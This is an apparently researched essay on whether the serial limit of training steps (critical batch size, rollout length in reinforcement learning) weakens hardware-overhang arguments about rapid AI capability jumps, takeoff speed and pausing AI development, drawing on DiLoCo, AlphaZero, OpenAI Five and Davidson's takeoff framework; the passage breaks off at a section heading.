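DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets several groups of chips train separately between updates to a shared set of parameters. Each group starts with the same parameters and takes perhaps a hundred ordinary steps on its own data. The groups then average their parameter changes, and a second optimiser treats this average as a gradient to update the shared parameters. Every group copies the result and starts again.

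Chips communicate much less if they exchange updates every hundred steps instead of every step. In the hypothetical run with 100 billion parameters, one set of gradients takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Exchanging that much data every step, which takes five seconds, requires about 40 gigabytes per second. Exchanging it every hundred steps requires only 0.4 gigabytes per second, so chips in different data centres could work on the same model.

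Google researchers published scaling laws for DiLoCo in 2025 and found that it increased the optimal batch size. Clark reports in *Import AI 404* that they tested their predictions on models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. DiLoCo reached a lower loss than ordinary data parallelism while cutting communication more than a hundredfold. Even with a single group, and so no results to exchange, it usually did better than ordinary training.

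The larger batch size matters most for the serial limit, because steps within each group still have to happen in order. If four groups each process a quarter of the old batch, the run takes as many steps as before. To finish sooner, the groups together need to process more data per step without losing much efficiency. DiLoCo's clearer benefit is that it makes scattered chips usable. An overhang might consist of many data centres with slow links between them, which ordinary training would struggle to combine. But the published tests used models far smaller than today's largest, so they are weak evidence about a frontier run.

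### Wider, shallower or sparser models

Making a model shallower and wider can also reduce serial work. Halving the number of layers halves the minimum time per step, and making each remaining layer about 40% larger in both dimensions keeps the number of parameters the same. The extra arithmetic within each layer can run in parallel, and larger matrix multiplications also use chips more fully.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much quality a model loses when it has fewer layers, so they inferred a rule for the number of layers from the models that Google DeepMind trained for its Chinchilla study. The rule gives about 80 layers for a model with 100 billion parameters and 150 for one with 1 trillion. It reflects one group's design choices, so models with half as many layers might work nearly as well.

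Sparser models, such as mixtures of experts, have a more ambiguous effect. Each expert sees only part of the batch, so its multiplications are smaller and use the hardware less efficiently. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, sparsity allows larger efficient runs only if the usable batch grows faster than the square root of the number of experts. With 64 experts and one active per token, the batch would have to grow more than eightfold. Recent mixture-of-experts models use unusually large batches, though sparsity may not be the only reason. In the simulation, sparse models on H100s stayed efficient up to 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, compared with 2 × 10²⁸ for dense ones.

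### What theory rules out

If training always needed a minimum number of sequential rounds, no optimiser could avoid them. Eric Balkanski and Yaron Singer's *Parallelization Does Not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) proves a minimum of this kind for convex functions, which have no separate valleys but can have sharp creases. The algorithm can use only the function's value and slope at the points it queries. In each round, it can query many points at once, up to any fixed power of the number of dimensions, n.

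With one query per round, ordinary descent reaches an error of about 1/√r after r rounds. Balkanski and Singer proved that for some functions, extra queries in each round can't improve this rate until r exceeds roughly the cube root of n. Arkadi Nemirovski had proved a similar result in 1994, and Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues extended the range to about √n in 2019.

The proofs use functions built to hide information. At every point, such a function equals the highest of many planes tilted in random directions. Each plane is slightly lower than the one before, so it affects the function's value only after the algorithm has descended the earlier ones. In a space with many dimensions, a random guess is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the next hidden direction, so millions of guesses in the same round reveal little more than one would.

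For a model with 100 billion parameters, the cube root of n is about 4,600 and √n is about 320,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The hypothetical run takes a million steps, so these theorems, even taken at face value, don't show that it needs that many.

Neural networks also differ from these worst cases. The tilted planes have no curvature except at the creases, so curvature information doesn't help find the bottom, but Abreu and colleagues found it very useful in language models. If the loss were a perfect bowl, an algorithm could measure the slope at n + 1 points in one round, work out the entire curvature and jump to the bottom in the next. For 100 billion parameters, that would take 100 billion gradients, more than anyone could compute. The theorems thus assume a loss that is harder to minimize than a real network's, and they allow far more parallel computation than is feasible.

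*A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a typical case instead of the worst one. Its model trains only the last layer, using a rule that keeps every step the same length however small the gradient becomes. When ordinary gradient descent would make the loss fall as 1/√t after t steps, this rule at first makes it fall as 1/t². Eventually the steps become too long to be stable. If gradient noise causes the instability, larger batches can reduce the number of steps with almost no extra computation. If the cause is the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, a larger batch doesn't speed up training for a similar amount of computation, and a wider model usually doesn't either. Real networks also train their earlier layers, which can change the curvature, so this limit may not apply to them.

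### What fewer steps would do to run time

Suppose the hypothetical 58-day run is already at its critical batch size. A new method divides the minimum number of steps by m, while the minimum amount of data stays the same. The developer also has k times as many chips and enlarges the batch in proportion. If each step still takes five seconds, the 2018 trade-off curve gives

run time = 29 days × (1/m + 1/k)

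| Reduction in minimum steps | Same chips | Ten times the chips | A hundred times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 days | 32 days | 29 days |
| 2 times | 43 days | 17 days | 15 days |
| 5 times | 35 days | 8.7 days | 6.1 days |
| 16 times | 31 days | 4.7 days | 2.1 days |

In this calculation, more chips alone or a better method alone can at most double the speed, but together they can shorten the run from two months to a few days. The bottom row uses Gauss-Newton's advantage over Muon, which no practical method has matched. A twofold to fivefold reduction is easier to imagine, and would still make a large stock of idle chips much more useful.

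Developers could adopt such a method quickly, because it would mainly require new software. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024, and Moonshot trained Kimi-K2 with a version of it in 2025. But methods that work on small models can fail on large ones. When NVIDIA researchers trained a model with 621 million parameters using the standard version of SOAP, the loss oscillated and then settled. With 8 billion parameters, training broke down. The optimiser was using outdated estimates of curvature, and the researchers fixed this by updating the estimates at every step with the latest gradient. They also had to change how their software divided models among chips, because Muon and SOAP need whole matrices.

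A lab with many idle chips could run such tests in parallel, but it would still have to wait for the longest ones to finish. A jump over several months therefore seems more plausible than one overnight. The size of the jump would also depend on which methods the lab already uses, and the leading companies rarely disclose this.

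## Does the limit bind in reinforcement learning, where systems have already passed human level?

Training on text teaches a model to predict what people wrote. In reinforcement learning, a model instead attempts tasks, and each update makes successful behaviour more likely. AI systems passed the best human players of Go and the computer game Dota 2 this way, and developers now use reinforcement learning after text training to make language models better at reasoning and long tasks. Very large batches remain useful on hard reinforcement-learning tasks, so extra chips can help more than they do in text training. But a training step also needs new attempts at the task, called rollouts, and even unlimited chips would not make a long rollout quick.

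### Why the gradients are noisier

A language model training on text gets a correct answer for every token, but in reinforcement learning a whole rollout may earn only one number, the reward. If an agent takes 200 actions and wins, the simplest update makes all 200 more likely, including the mistakes. The same 200 actions might lose the next game through bad luck, so it takes an average over many rollouts to show which actions tend to lead to a win. McCandlish and colleagues therefore expected a higher gradient noise scale in complex reinforcement-learning tasks, especially those with rare or long-delayed rewards.

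Many methods compare attempts at the same problem, so a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If rewards are so rare that the model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, every attempt fails in 98% of groups of 16 and 37% of groups of 1,000.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how fast gradient noise can grow with the length of a task. If a rollout of H actions earns a single reward between 0 and 1, the variance of its gradient is at most C × H, where C is a ceiling on the average squared size of one action's contribution. An upper bound doesn't show that the noise actually grows, so the researchers also measured it in two simulated control tasks. Lengthening each rollout 40-fold, from 5 actions to 200, raised the noise scale 41-fold for a pendulum (from 13 to 533 rollouts) and 28-fold for a running robot (from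 144 to 4,032), so the growth was close to proportional.

The 2018 measurements by McCandlish and colleagues cover much harder games:

| Task | Critical batch size, early in training | Critical batch size, average | Simple noise scale, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 100 to 1,000 frames | 400 to 8,000 | 1,000 to 20,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 50,000 frames | 3 million | 300,000 |
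| Dota 2, five against five | not measured | over 8 million (estimate) | 24 million |

"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" also reports that the Dota agents didn't need many more training steps than the Atari agents, although the noise scale was roughly a thousand times larger. It suggests that perhaps much of the extra computation needed for more powerful models "will be parallelizable". If that holds in general, a developer with a hundred times the chips could train a much stronger system in little more time than the weaker one took.

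The evidence for this is thin. It comes from comparing two kinds of game, with different algorithms and networks. A full set of test runs would have cost too much, so the figure of 8 million is just the batch size that OpenAI's Dota team was using. It is a lower bound on the critical batch size only if the team's batches were still efficient, and the team's later tests give reason to doubt that.

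### How game-playing systems passed the best humans

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. In each position it searched ahead for a better move than its network would have chosen, and the network then learned to imitate the search and predict the winner. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. After three days and 700,000 training steps, each on a batch of 2,048 positions, it beat that version by 100 games to none.

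AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, with batches of 4,096 positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives 700,000 steps for each game:

| Game | Training time | Time per step | Games of self-play | Time to overtake the earlier champion program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 0.05 seconds | 44 million | 4 hours |
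| Shogi | 12 hours | 0.06 seconds | 24 million | under 2 hours |
| Go | 34 hours | 0.17 seconds | 21 million | 8 hours |

The champion program for Go was the one that had beaten Lee Sedol. The chess champion, Stockfish, was already far stronger than any person.

Self-play was the easiest part to spread across chips. AlphaZero spent 40 milliseconds on a chess move, so a game of 80 moves lasted about three seconds. Playing 44 million games one after another would have taken four and a half years, so finishing them in nine hours required playing about 4,300 at once. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to play the games and only 64 to train the network. The 700,000 training steps still ran one after another, but each was short enough that they all finished in the same nine hours.

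OpenAI Five, an agent with 159 million parameters, played Dota 2, a team game that lasts about 45 minutes and hides most of the map from each side. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agent trained on batches of 1 to 3 million timesteps, the moments at which it chooses an action. At its peak, training used 1,536 graphics processors for parameter updates alone, while other machines played the games. There was an update roughly every two seconds, or about 8 million over 180 days of training, eleven times as many as for AlphaZero.

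The run began in June 2018, and in April 2019 the agent beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. The 180 days of training took ten months because of restarts and reversals, and the developers changed the network, the training set-up or the version of the game more than twenty times. They then started again with the final design, in a run called Rerun. The new agent needed a fifth of the computation and won over 98% of its games against the old one. Finding the right design took longer than training with it, whether Rerun lasted two months, as Berner and colleagues say, or less than four weeks, as the dates they list for it (18 May to 12 June 2019) imply.

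They also tested how larger batches affected training speed, in small runs covering about the first week of training. A batch of 983,000 timesteps, the size used in Rerun, took eight times the hardware of a batch of 123,000 and reached a fixed level of skill about 2.5 times as fast. Fitting the 2018 trade-off curve to those two results puts the critical batch size at about 270,000 timesteps. At that stage of training, unlimited chips would have made Rerun only about 27% faster.

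The limit was probably higher later in training. The speed-up seemed to grow as the agents became more skilled, and the average critical batch size for the one-against-one game was sixty times its early value. Berner and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every batch size, which puts large batches at a disadvantage. They estimated that Rerun, which took two months, would have taken at least five with the smaller batch.

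These systems quickly went from top human play to far beyond it, using huge numbers of chips in parallel, and the batch limit didn't prevent that. But games suit this kind of training unusually well. A game program simulates the game perfectly, can easily run millions of rollouts, and always identifies the winner. Nobody can simulate a clinical trial or a business negotiation that way. Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage, so the agent keeps winning some games and losing others, whereas most tasks outside games have no such opponent.

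The skills were narrow, too. AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota's 117 characters, and hand-written rules chose the order in which it bought equipment. Berner and colleagues expected their methods to work for any continuous game between two opposing teams, provided developers could simulate hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Mathematics and programming share part of that advantage because a program can often check the answer. Language models have made much of their progress through reinforcement learning in these fields.

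### How long does each step have to wait?

To train a language model on mathematics problems, a developer has it write several solutions to each problem, grades them with a program and uses the grades to update the model. The updated model then writes the next batch of solutions. If every step uses only rollouts from the latest version of the model, then

run time = number of steps × (time for the slowest rollout + time for the update)

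Suppose a run needs 1,000 steps and the updates take no time. The run lasts about a week if each rollout takes ten minutes, and about 2.7 years if each takes a day. A hundred times as many chips could produce a hundred times as many rollouts per step, but the run would finish sooner only if the larger batch let the model learn in fewer steps.

A ten-minute rollout is realistic for a hard problem today. A model that writes 50 tokens per second needs 11 minutes for a solution of 32,768 tokens. At the same speed, a day-long rollout would contain 4.3 million tokens, though an agent could spend much of the day waiting for a large program to compile or an experiment to finish.

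A larger batch is also more likely to include a very slow rollout. If one rollout in a thousand takes an hour instead of ten minutes, a batch of 1,024 includes at least one slow rollout 64% of the time, and a batch of 8,192 almost always does. At the larger size, a developer who waits for every rollout to finish would need about six weeks for 1,000 steps instead of one week.

Extra chips can shorten a rollout somewhat, because each chip then works on fewer responses at once. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the reverse case at the Chinese company Tencent, giving the same hardware more responses to generate. Collecting 256 responses took 39 seconds, and collecting 1,024 took 68 seconds. The paper models this time as a fixed part plus a part proportional to the number of responses. Fitted to the two measurements, the fixed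 part is about 29 seconds, so spreading the 1,024 responses over unlimited chips would make collection only a little more than twice as fast. Splitting the model more finely could reduce the fixed part, but the model would still have to generate each response one token at a time.

### Can larger batches replace steps?

The Tencent experiments are encouraging for a developer with spare chips. Li and colleagues trained a language model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems until it scored about 77% on recent questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They varied the number of responses per step, used a fresh set for each step, and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The last column of this table is calculated rather than measured. It assumes that the number of chips grows with the batch, so every step takes four minutes, as it does with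 the smallest batch.

| Responses per step | Steps | Total responses | Hours on the same chips | Hours if chips grow with the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 | 4.1 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 | 0.8 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 | 0.4 |

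Larger batches wasted almost nothing up to 8,192 responses. Sixteen times the chips would have cut the run from 13.6 hours to about one. Beyond 8,192, the model needed 60% more responses, but the last doubling still halved the number of steps, so the experiment didn't reach the minimum number of steps. The learning rate mattered a great deal. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without changing the learning rate, the model needed 100 steps instead of 60.

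These numbers are rough because the researchers tested the model only at intervals, and its score at the step they counted ranged from 76.7% to 79.6%. More importantly, the training was short and began with a model that could already reason well, so we can't infer from the six-step result how many steps a model would need to learn something much harder.

*Two Clocks* reports a less favourable result for another common recipe, which splits each batch of rollouts into several parts and takes a training step on each. In its main experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took eight steps per batch. When the batch grew from 512 to 4,096 responses, the model needed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many responses to reach the same accuracy, depending on the learning rate. So with eight times the chips, training would have been 3.4 to 5.7 times as fast. The critical batch size fell from about 9,000 responses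 to 2,000 as the learning rate rose tenfold, and even 9,000 was far below the measured noise scale.

*Two Clocks* attributes this to the square-root rule, which gives large batches fewer but longer steps. The model moves just as far in total per response, but long steps lose more of their progress to the curvature of the loss. A developer who tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size might lose less. Batch-size warm-up also worked nearly as well as the best fixed batch, even though the model generated three quarters of its responses in large batches.

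Large batches can improve a model's final performance as well as speed up training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Runs with larger batches learned more slowly at first but levelled off at a higher score. Small-batch runs stopped improving on outside tests while their scores on problems similar to those used in training were still rising. A developer who compared batch sizes early in a run would therefore choose one that was too small.

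Developers nonetheless use smaller batches for reinforcement learning than for text training, as *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) points out. Part of the difference comes from counting responses rather than tokens. The standard batch in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues was 768 responses, but each response could run to about 14,000 tokens, for a total of up to 11 million. *Adaptive Batch Scaling* also proposes a form of batch-size warm-up, using small batches only while learning is unstable. If this is right, current batch sizes don't show how many chips the later part of a run could use.

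### Training on stale rollouts

Developers can avoid most of the waiting by having some chips generate rollouts while others update the model. But a rollout may then come from an older version of the model than the one learning from it. Such data is called stale, and it shows the results of choices that the current model might no longer make.

Khatri and colleagues preferred a method called PipelineRL, in which the chips that generate responses never stop. Whenever an update finishes, these chips load the new parameters and continue their unfinished responses. PipelineRL reached about the same final score as a more conventional method but needed less computation, because fewer chips sat idle. It worked best when the updates could run at most eight steps ahead of the chips generating responses.

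A limit on staleness still makes long rollouts slow down training. If no rollout may begin more than k steps before the model learns from it, at most k steps fit into the length of one rollout:

shortest run time = number of steps × rollout time ÷ k

With k = 8, the run of 1,000 steps takes at least 21 hours with ten-minute rollouts and 125 days with day-long ones. Both figures would double with a staleness of four versions, which Wei and colleagues allowed when they trained agents to carry out tasks with computer commands. PipelineRL loosens the limit somewhat because newer versions of the model write the later parts of a long response. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues had 7,400 steps, which would take two and a half years with day-long rollouts and k = 8.

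OpenAI had the same problem with Dota, where a rollout could last two hours. The games ran at half their normal speed because that let slightly more than twice as many run in parallel. If every update had waited for complete games played by the latest model, the team could have made only about 2,200 updates in 180 days instead of 8 million. At first the team kept updating the model while the games finished, so the data was thousands of updates old when it arrived. Berner and colleagues found that the resulting gradients were "often useless or destructive".

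To solve this, they trained the agent on fragments of about half a minute of play, sent in while the game was still in progress. Even then, data a few minutes out of date slowed learning considerably. They also could not make up for scarce data by reusing it. Using each piece two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent.

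The Dota agent could learn from fragments of games because it also earned small rewards during play, such as for collecting resources, and because it had a critic, a part of the network that predicts future rewards. The critic's predictions can indicate whether a fragment improved the agent's position before the game ends. A language-model agent on a day-long task often gets only a pass or a fail at the end. A good critic might let it learn sooner, but the critic's predictions would have to be accurate for half-finished work.

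Wei and colleagues tested critics for a different purpose, reducing noise in the gradient. On the computer-command tasks, a method with a critic and 128 rollouts per step did as well as a method without a critic that used 512, with about a quarter of the computation. When both used 2,048 rollouts per step, they did equally well. A developer with plenty of chips can therefore replace a critic with more rollouts when the aim is a less noisy gradient, but extra rollouts can't give an early estimate of whether a day-long task will succeed.

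Very stale data can also make training collapse. Many recipes use clipping, which ignores a token if its probability has changed too much since the model generated it. In *Two Clocks*, most runs without clipping collapsed. Batches of 512 and 4,096 responses collapsed after similar amounts of data, between 30,000 and 50,000 responses, although the larger batch had taken only 56 to 80 steps and the smaller one 648. Clipping delayed the collapse and helped the large batch most. This suggests that large batches are no less stable than small ones for a given amount of data, as long as developers keep safeguards like clipping.

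Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips. In the computer-command experiments without a critic, generating rollouts took about 80% of the estimated GPU time, and separate rollouts need no communication with one another. Older chips in small groups, which are awkward to use for a single text-training run, could do much of this generation. But if they generate tokens more slowly, each rollout takes longer, and fewer training steps fit into a month.

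### How much does more reinforcement learning buy?

Even if reinforcement learning parallelised perfectly, more of it might not improve a model much. The philosopher Toby Ord made this argument in October 2025, using charts OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models. For o1, using a hundred times more computation in reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AIME problems from about 33% to 66%. Using a hundred times more computation to answer the problems raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the rate for reinforcement learning, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more computation. Results for the next model, o3, followed a similar trend.

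Ord then compared this with text training. Others had estimated that a model needs about 1,000 times more computation while answering to match the effect of 100 times more text training, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as computation while answering does, matching that step would take a million times more reinforcement learning. This is probably because the model learns so little from each rollout, since thousands of tokens of work may produce only a single pass or fail.

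The early gains added little to total training computation only because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 3.75% as much computation as its text training. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds about 9% to the total when its share is 1%, but multiplies the total by 5.5 when it already uses as much computation as text training. On Ord's figures, an overhang of a hundred times more chips, used entirely for reinforcement learning, would help about as much as letting the old model think ten times longer.

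The million-fold figure is fragile, because it multiplies several rough estimates, some of them read off charts for a test on which no model can score above 100%. It also assumes that the methods stay the same. Khatri and colleagues provide evidence both for and against Ord's view. They found that the score from reinforcement learning follows an S-shaped curve:

gain = largest possible gain ÷ (1 + (M/C)^b)

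C is the computation used so far, M is the amount that gives half the possible gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. For the best recipe, b was about 2, so three times M gives 90% of the possible gain and ten times M gives 99%. Early results predicted the rest of a run well, including one of 100,000 GPU-hours. For a given model and set of problems, spare chips therefore bring a developer to the ceiling sooner but add almost nothing after that.

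But the ceiling also depended on the training recipe. In one comparison, doing the last part of the model's arithmetic at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved, with little extra computation. A lab with many spare chips could test more such changes at once. Models have also improved quickly since late 2025, which counts against Ord's expectation of slower progress, though the leading companies don't disclose how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

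Two other changes raised the ceiling, and both add serial work. Allowing responses of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a better final score, and the longer responses take more than twice as long to generate. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. But a developer first has to train the larger model on text, which is itself a long series of steps.

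## Which hardware overhang arguments does the limit weaken?

The batch limit matters only to arguments that need a single training run to absorb a sudden supply of chips. These include the argument that extra chips would allow a much larger training run, some models of takeoff, and the argument that a pause in AI development would backfire. The limit doesn't affect arguments that rely on running many copies of a finished model. People who make the affected arguments rarely discuss batch size, so most of the links between their premises and the limit are inferences from the earlier calculations.

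### Many copies of one model

The argument that copies alone could produce a jump has three premises:

1. Training a model takes far more computation than running it.
2. When training ends, the same chips can therefore run a very large number of copies.
3. Many copies of a human-level system, working together, would be superhuman.

Meta trained Llama 3 70B on a cluster of about 24,000 H100 chips. If each chip can generate 2,000 tokens per second with the finished model, the cluster can run 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens per second each.

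Batch size has some bearing on how many copies the training cluster can run by itself. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on one, so in principle

number of copies = 3 × batch size ÷ (time per step × tokens per second per copy)

For the hypothetical run, this again gives 600,000 copies. Model size cancels out, so a developer who trains a model ten times larger, with the same batch and step time, needs ten times the chips but ends up with the same number of copies. The developer can also run copies on chips that weren't used in training. If the batch limit prevents training from making good use of a large stock of chips, the obvious use for the rest is running copies.

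Memory limits the number of copies more than arithmetic does. Each copy must store intermediate results for everything it has read and written in its current task, and copies working on different tasks can't share most of this. Suppose the model with 100 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes and each copy needs another 10 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, enough for the model and 54 copies. The 3,000 chips would fill 375 servers and run about 20,000 copies, although each copy could write faster than ten tokens per second.

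### Do copies add up to a superhuman system?

The world already has more than 8 billion people, so 20,000 or even a million extra experts wouldn't obviously transform it. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), a study of how fast AI might go from useful to far beyond human, treats the ability to run 10 billion AGIs as the point where AI's collective abilities significantly exceed humanity's. An AGI here is an AI that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a person can. In the report's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises economic output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay the same.

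Copies could improve the technology, so a lot depends on how well they do research together. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* why they might not do this well. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams might make the same discovery, and the second discovery is mostly worthless. More researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts, have researchers do them at the same time and combine the results.

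Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, proposes that effective research is limited by either the researchers and their equipment or the means of dividing and coordinating their work, whichever is scarcer. Dividing and coordinating work has rarely been the bottleneck, because the number of researchers has grown slowly. An overhang could suddenly increase that number and make it the bottleneck.

Copies of an AI model have advantages over human researchers in coordination. New copies can start with the same parameters and background information, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. If one copy learns something useful, developers can train the model on it and update all the others. Trammell thinks switching from human to AI researchers could cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together productively.

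The main disadvantage is that copies make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If 500 copies each have an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, and a program can check the answers, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But if all the copies share a blind spot that covers 30% of problems, no number of them will solve more than 70%. Today's copies are much less varied than a human team, though developers may eventually be able to make them more varied, since a neural network is easier to modify than a brain.

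Sceptics also point to human organisations, which get far more done than one person but aren't much smarter than their best members. Tasks that take many steps in a row need faster copies of a model rather than more copies. Specialised chips can run a single copy of a 70-billion-parameter model at around 300 tokens per second.

Copies are therefore most likely to be superhuman at work that divides easily and has results a program can check, such as searching a large piece of software for bugs. It is much less clear that they could produce an insight that none could reach alone. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Trammell says researchers have barely studied this. The first two premises of the copies argument are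 strong, and the third is uncertain for reasons unrelated to batch size.

### A training run a hundred times larger

Two months after OpenAI published GPT-3, Andy Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, warned that much larger models might be only months away. Jones meant an overhang of money as much as of chips, and the argument ran roughly like this:

1. GPT-3 cost about $5 million in computation, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent around $100 billion a year on research and capital. A project costing $1 billion was well within their reach.
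2. GPT-3 had such obvious commercial value that their executives would want to spend the money.
3. Models would keep improving with scale.
4. A developer could obtain a hundred times the hardware, and use it in one training run, within months.

The batch limit affects only the fourth premise, and Jones listed several other obstacles to that premise. Connecting 500 of NVIDIA's V100 chips was one challenge, and connecting 500,000 was "another entirely". Jones thought engineers could probably design algorithms to get around this, though testing them might take longer than a few months. The supply of chips was also limited. GPT-3's hardware came to about 1% of NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre sales, so a few projects a hundred times larger could have bought up everything NVIDIA made. Jones was less worried about running out of training text, since the world's books alone contain more than 10 trillion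 words.

Batch size wasn't on the list, but we can estimate how it would have affected a run with a hundred times GPT-3's training compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The compute-optimal choice for that run is a model with about 510 billion parameters, trained on about 10 trillion tokens of text. For that much text, the D^0.47 law gives a critical batch size of about 23 million tokens, seven times the largest batch OpenAI used for GPT-3. At that batch size, the run would need about 440,000 steps, compared with roughly 94,000 for GPT-3.

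At five seconds a step, that takes 26 days. The run would have needed about 470,000 V100s at the speed Jones assumed, close to the 500,000 that Jones found daunting. Nobody knew the D^0.47 law in 2020, so a cautious developer might have kept GPT-3's batch size of 3.2 million tokens. The run would then have taken 3.2 million steps, or about six months. In either case, the batch limit would have added serial time without ruling out the jump.

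A commenter on Jones's post suggested that a developer who couldn't connect that many chips could instead train many smaller models and combine their answers. The batch limit applies to each model separately, so any number of them can train in parallel. The commenter accepted that the result might not be as good as one large model.

The jump didn't happen in months. Nine months later, Jones called the post "shrill" and wrote that events had fallen well short of those fears. Jones still believed that companies could afford vastly larger projects, but had overestimated how readily the people who controlled the budgets would fund them. The largest known training run in late 2024 used about 160 times as much computation as GPT-3, so an increase that Jones thought possible in months took up to four years. The second premise failed first, so the technical obstacles to the fourth were never properly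 tested.

### Takeoff models that count computation

Davidson's framework estimates the length of a takeoff with a division, which Coefficient Giving, the funder that published the report under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, gives in its summary:

takeoff time ≈ capabilities distance ÷ average speed

The distance runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by how much people earned from it in 2020. Davidson measures it in effective compute, which is FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half as many FLOP for the same result doubles effective compute. Davidson's best guess for the distance in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a shorter account of the work, is a factor of 10,000. The speed comes from a simulation of the whole economy,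 in which better software, better hardware and growing budgets for training runs all add effective compute.

In this framework, the computation used in training determines which tasks an AI can do, and the computation available afterwards determines how many copies can do them. If an AI could perform half of all cognitive tasks but the world had only enough chips to run one copy, it couldn't replace the people who do that work. Davidson's main measure of takeoff requires enough chips both to train the AI and to run the copies.

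The division leaves out how long a training run takes, but including it would often make no difference. If every run took two months, the 20% system and the 100% system would both arrive two months later, and the time between them would stay the same. The batch limit lengthens takeoff only to the extent that the 100% system takes longer to train than the 20% system.

Davidson's model doesn't include this effect, but the earlier calculations allow a rough estimate. Suppose the 20% system comes from the hypothetical 58-day run. If better algorithms and extra computation each contribute a factor of 100 to the 10,000-fold increase, the final run takes 69 to 128 days with five-second steps, which makes takeoff 11 to 70 days longer.

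If the whole factor of 10,000 had to come from extra computation, the final run would take between three and a half months and a year by the same method. The run would also need about 2,000 to 6,000 trillion tokens of text, at least 40 times as much as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used. The delay would matter little if takeoff lasts several years, but it could considerably lengthen a takeoff that would otherwise last a few months.

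AI capabilities could also increase quickly without changing the world quickly. Davidson treats the two separately because regulation, safety concerns and shortages of physical equipment could delay the use of very capable AI for years.

### Would a pause make the later jump faster?

The best-known political use of the overhang idea is as an argument against pausing AI development:

1. While a pause stops large training runs, companies keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms.
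2. When the pause ends, developers can use all of this progress at once.
3. Capabilities then rise faster than they would have without the pause.
4. Safety researchers therefore get less time with systems that are nearly as capable as the dangerous ones, which is when their work is most useful.

The batch limit affects the second premise. Some people have gone further and argued for developing AI as fast as possible, so that the most capable systems always need most of the world's chips and no surplus can build up. According to the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman gave this reason in 2023 for moving fast, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. That would make any later surplus larger.

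A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024), a post that defends pauses, estimated how large the overhang could be. If each new generation of NVIDIA's graphics cards is four times better than the last, three generations during a three-year pause give a factor of 64. Algorithms improve at least as fast, which raises the factor to 4,096. If developers also become willing to double their spending each year, the first training run after the pause could be about 32,000 times larger.

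The estimate is too high, at least for the hardware. NVIDIA released the 3090 in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in 2025, so three generations take six or seven years. Better algorithms also reduce the FLOP needed for a given ability, so they don't require a longer run. Only the hardware and the spending, together a factor of 512, would increase the computation. By the same method as before, a run 512 times larger than the hypothetical one would take between two and a half and six months with five-second steps. It would need 300 to 700 trillion tokens, so finding enough text could easily be a bigger problem than training time.

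### A model of how a pause could backfire

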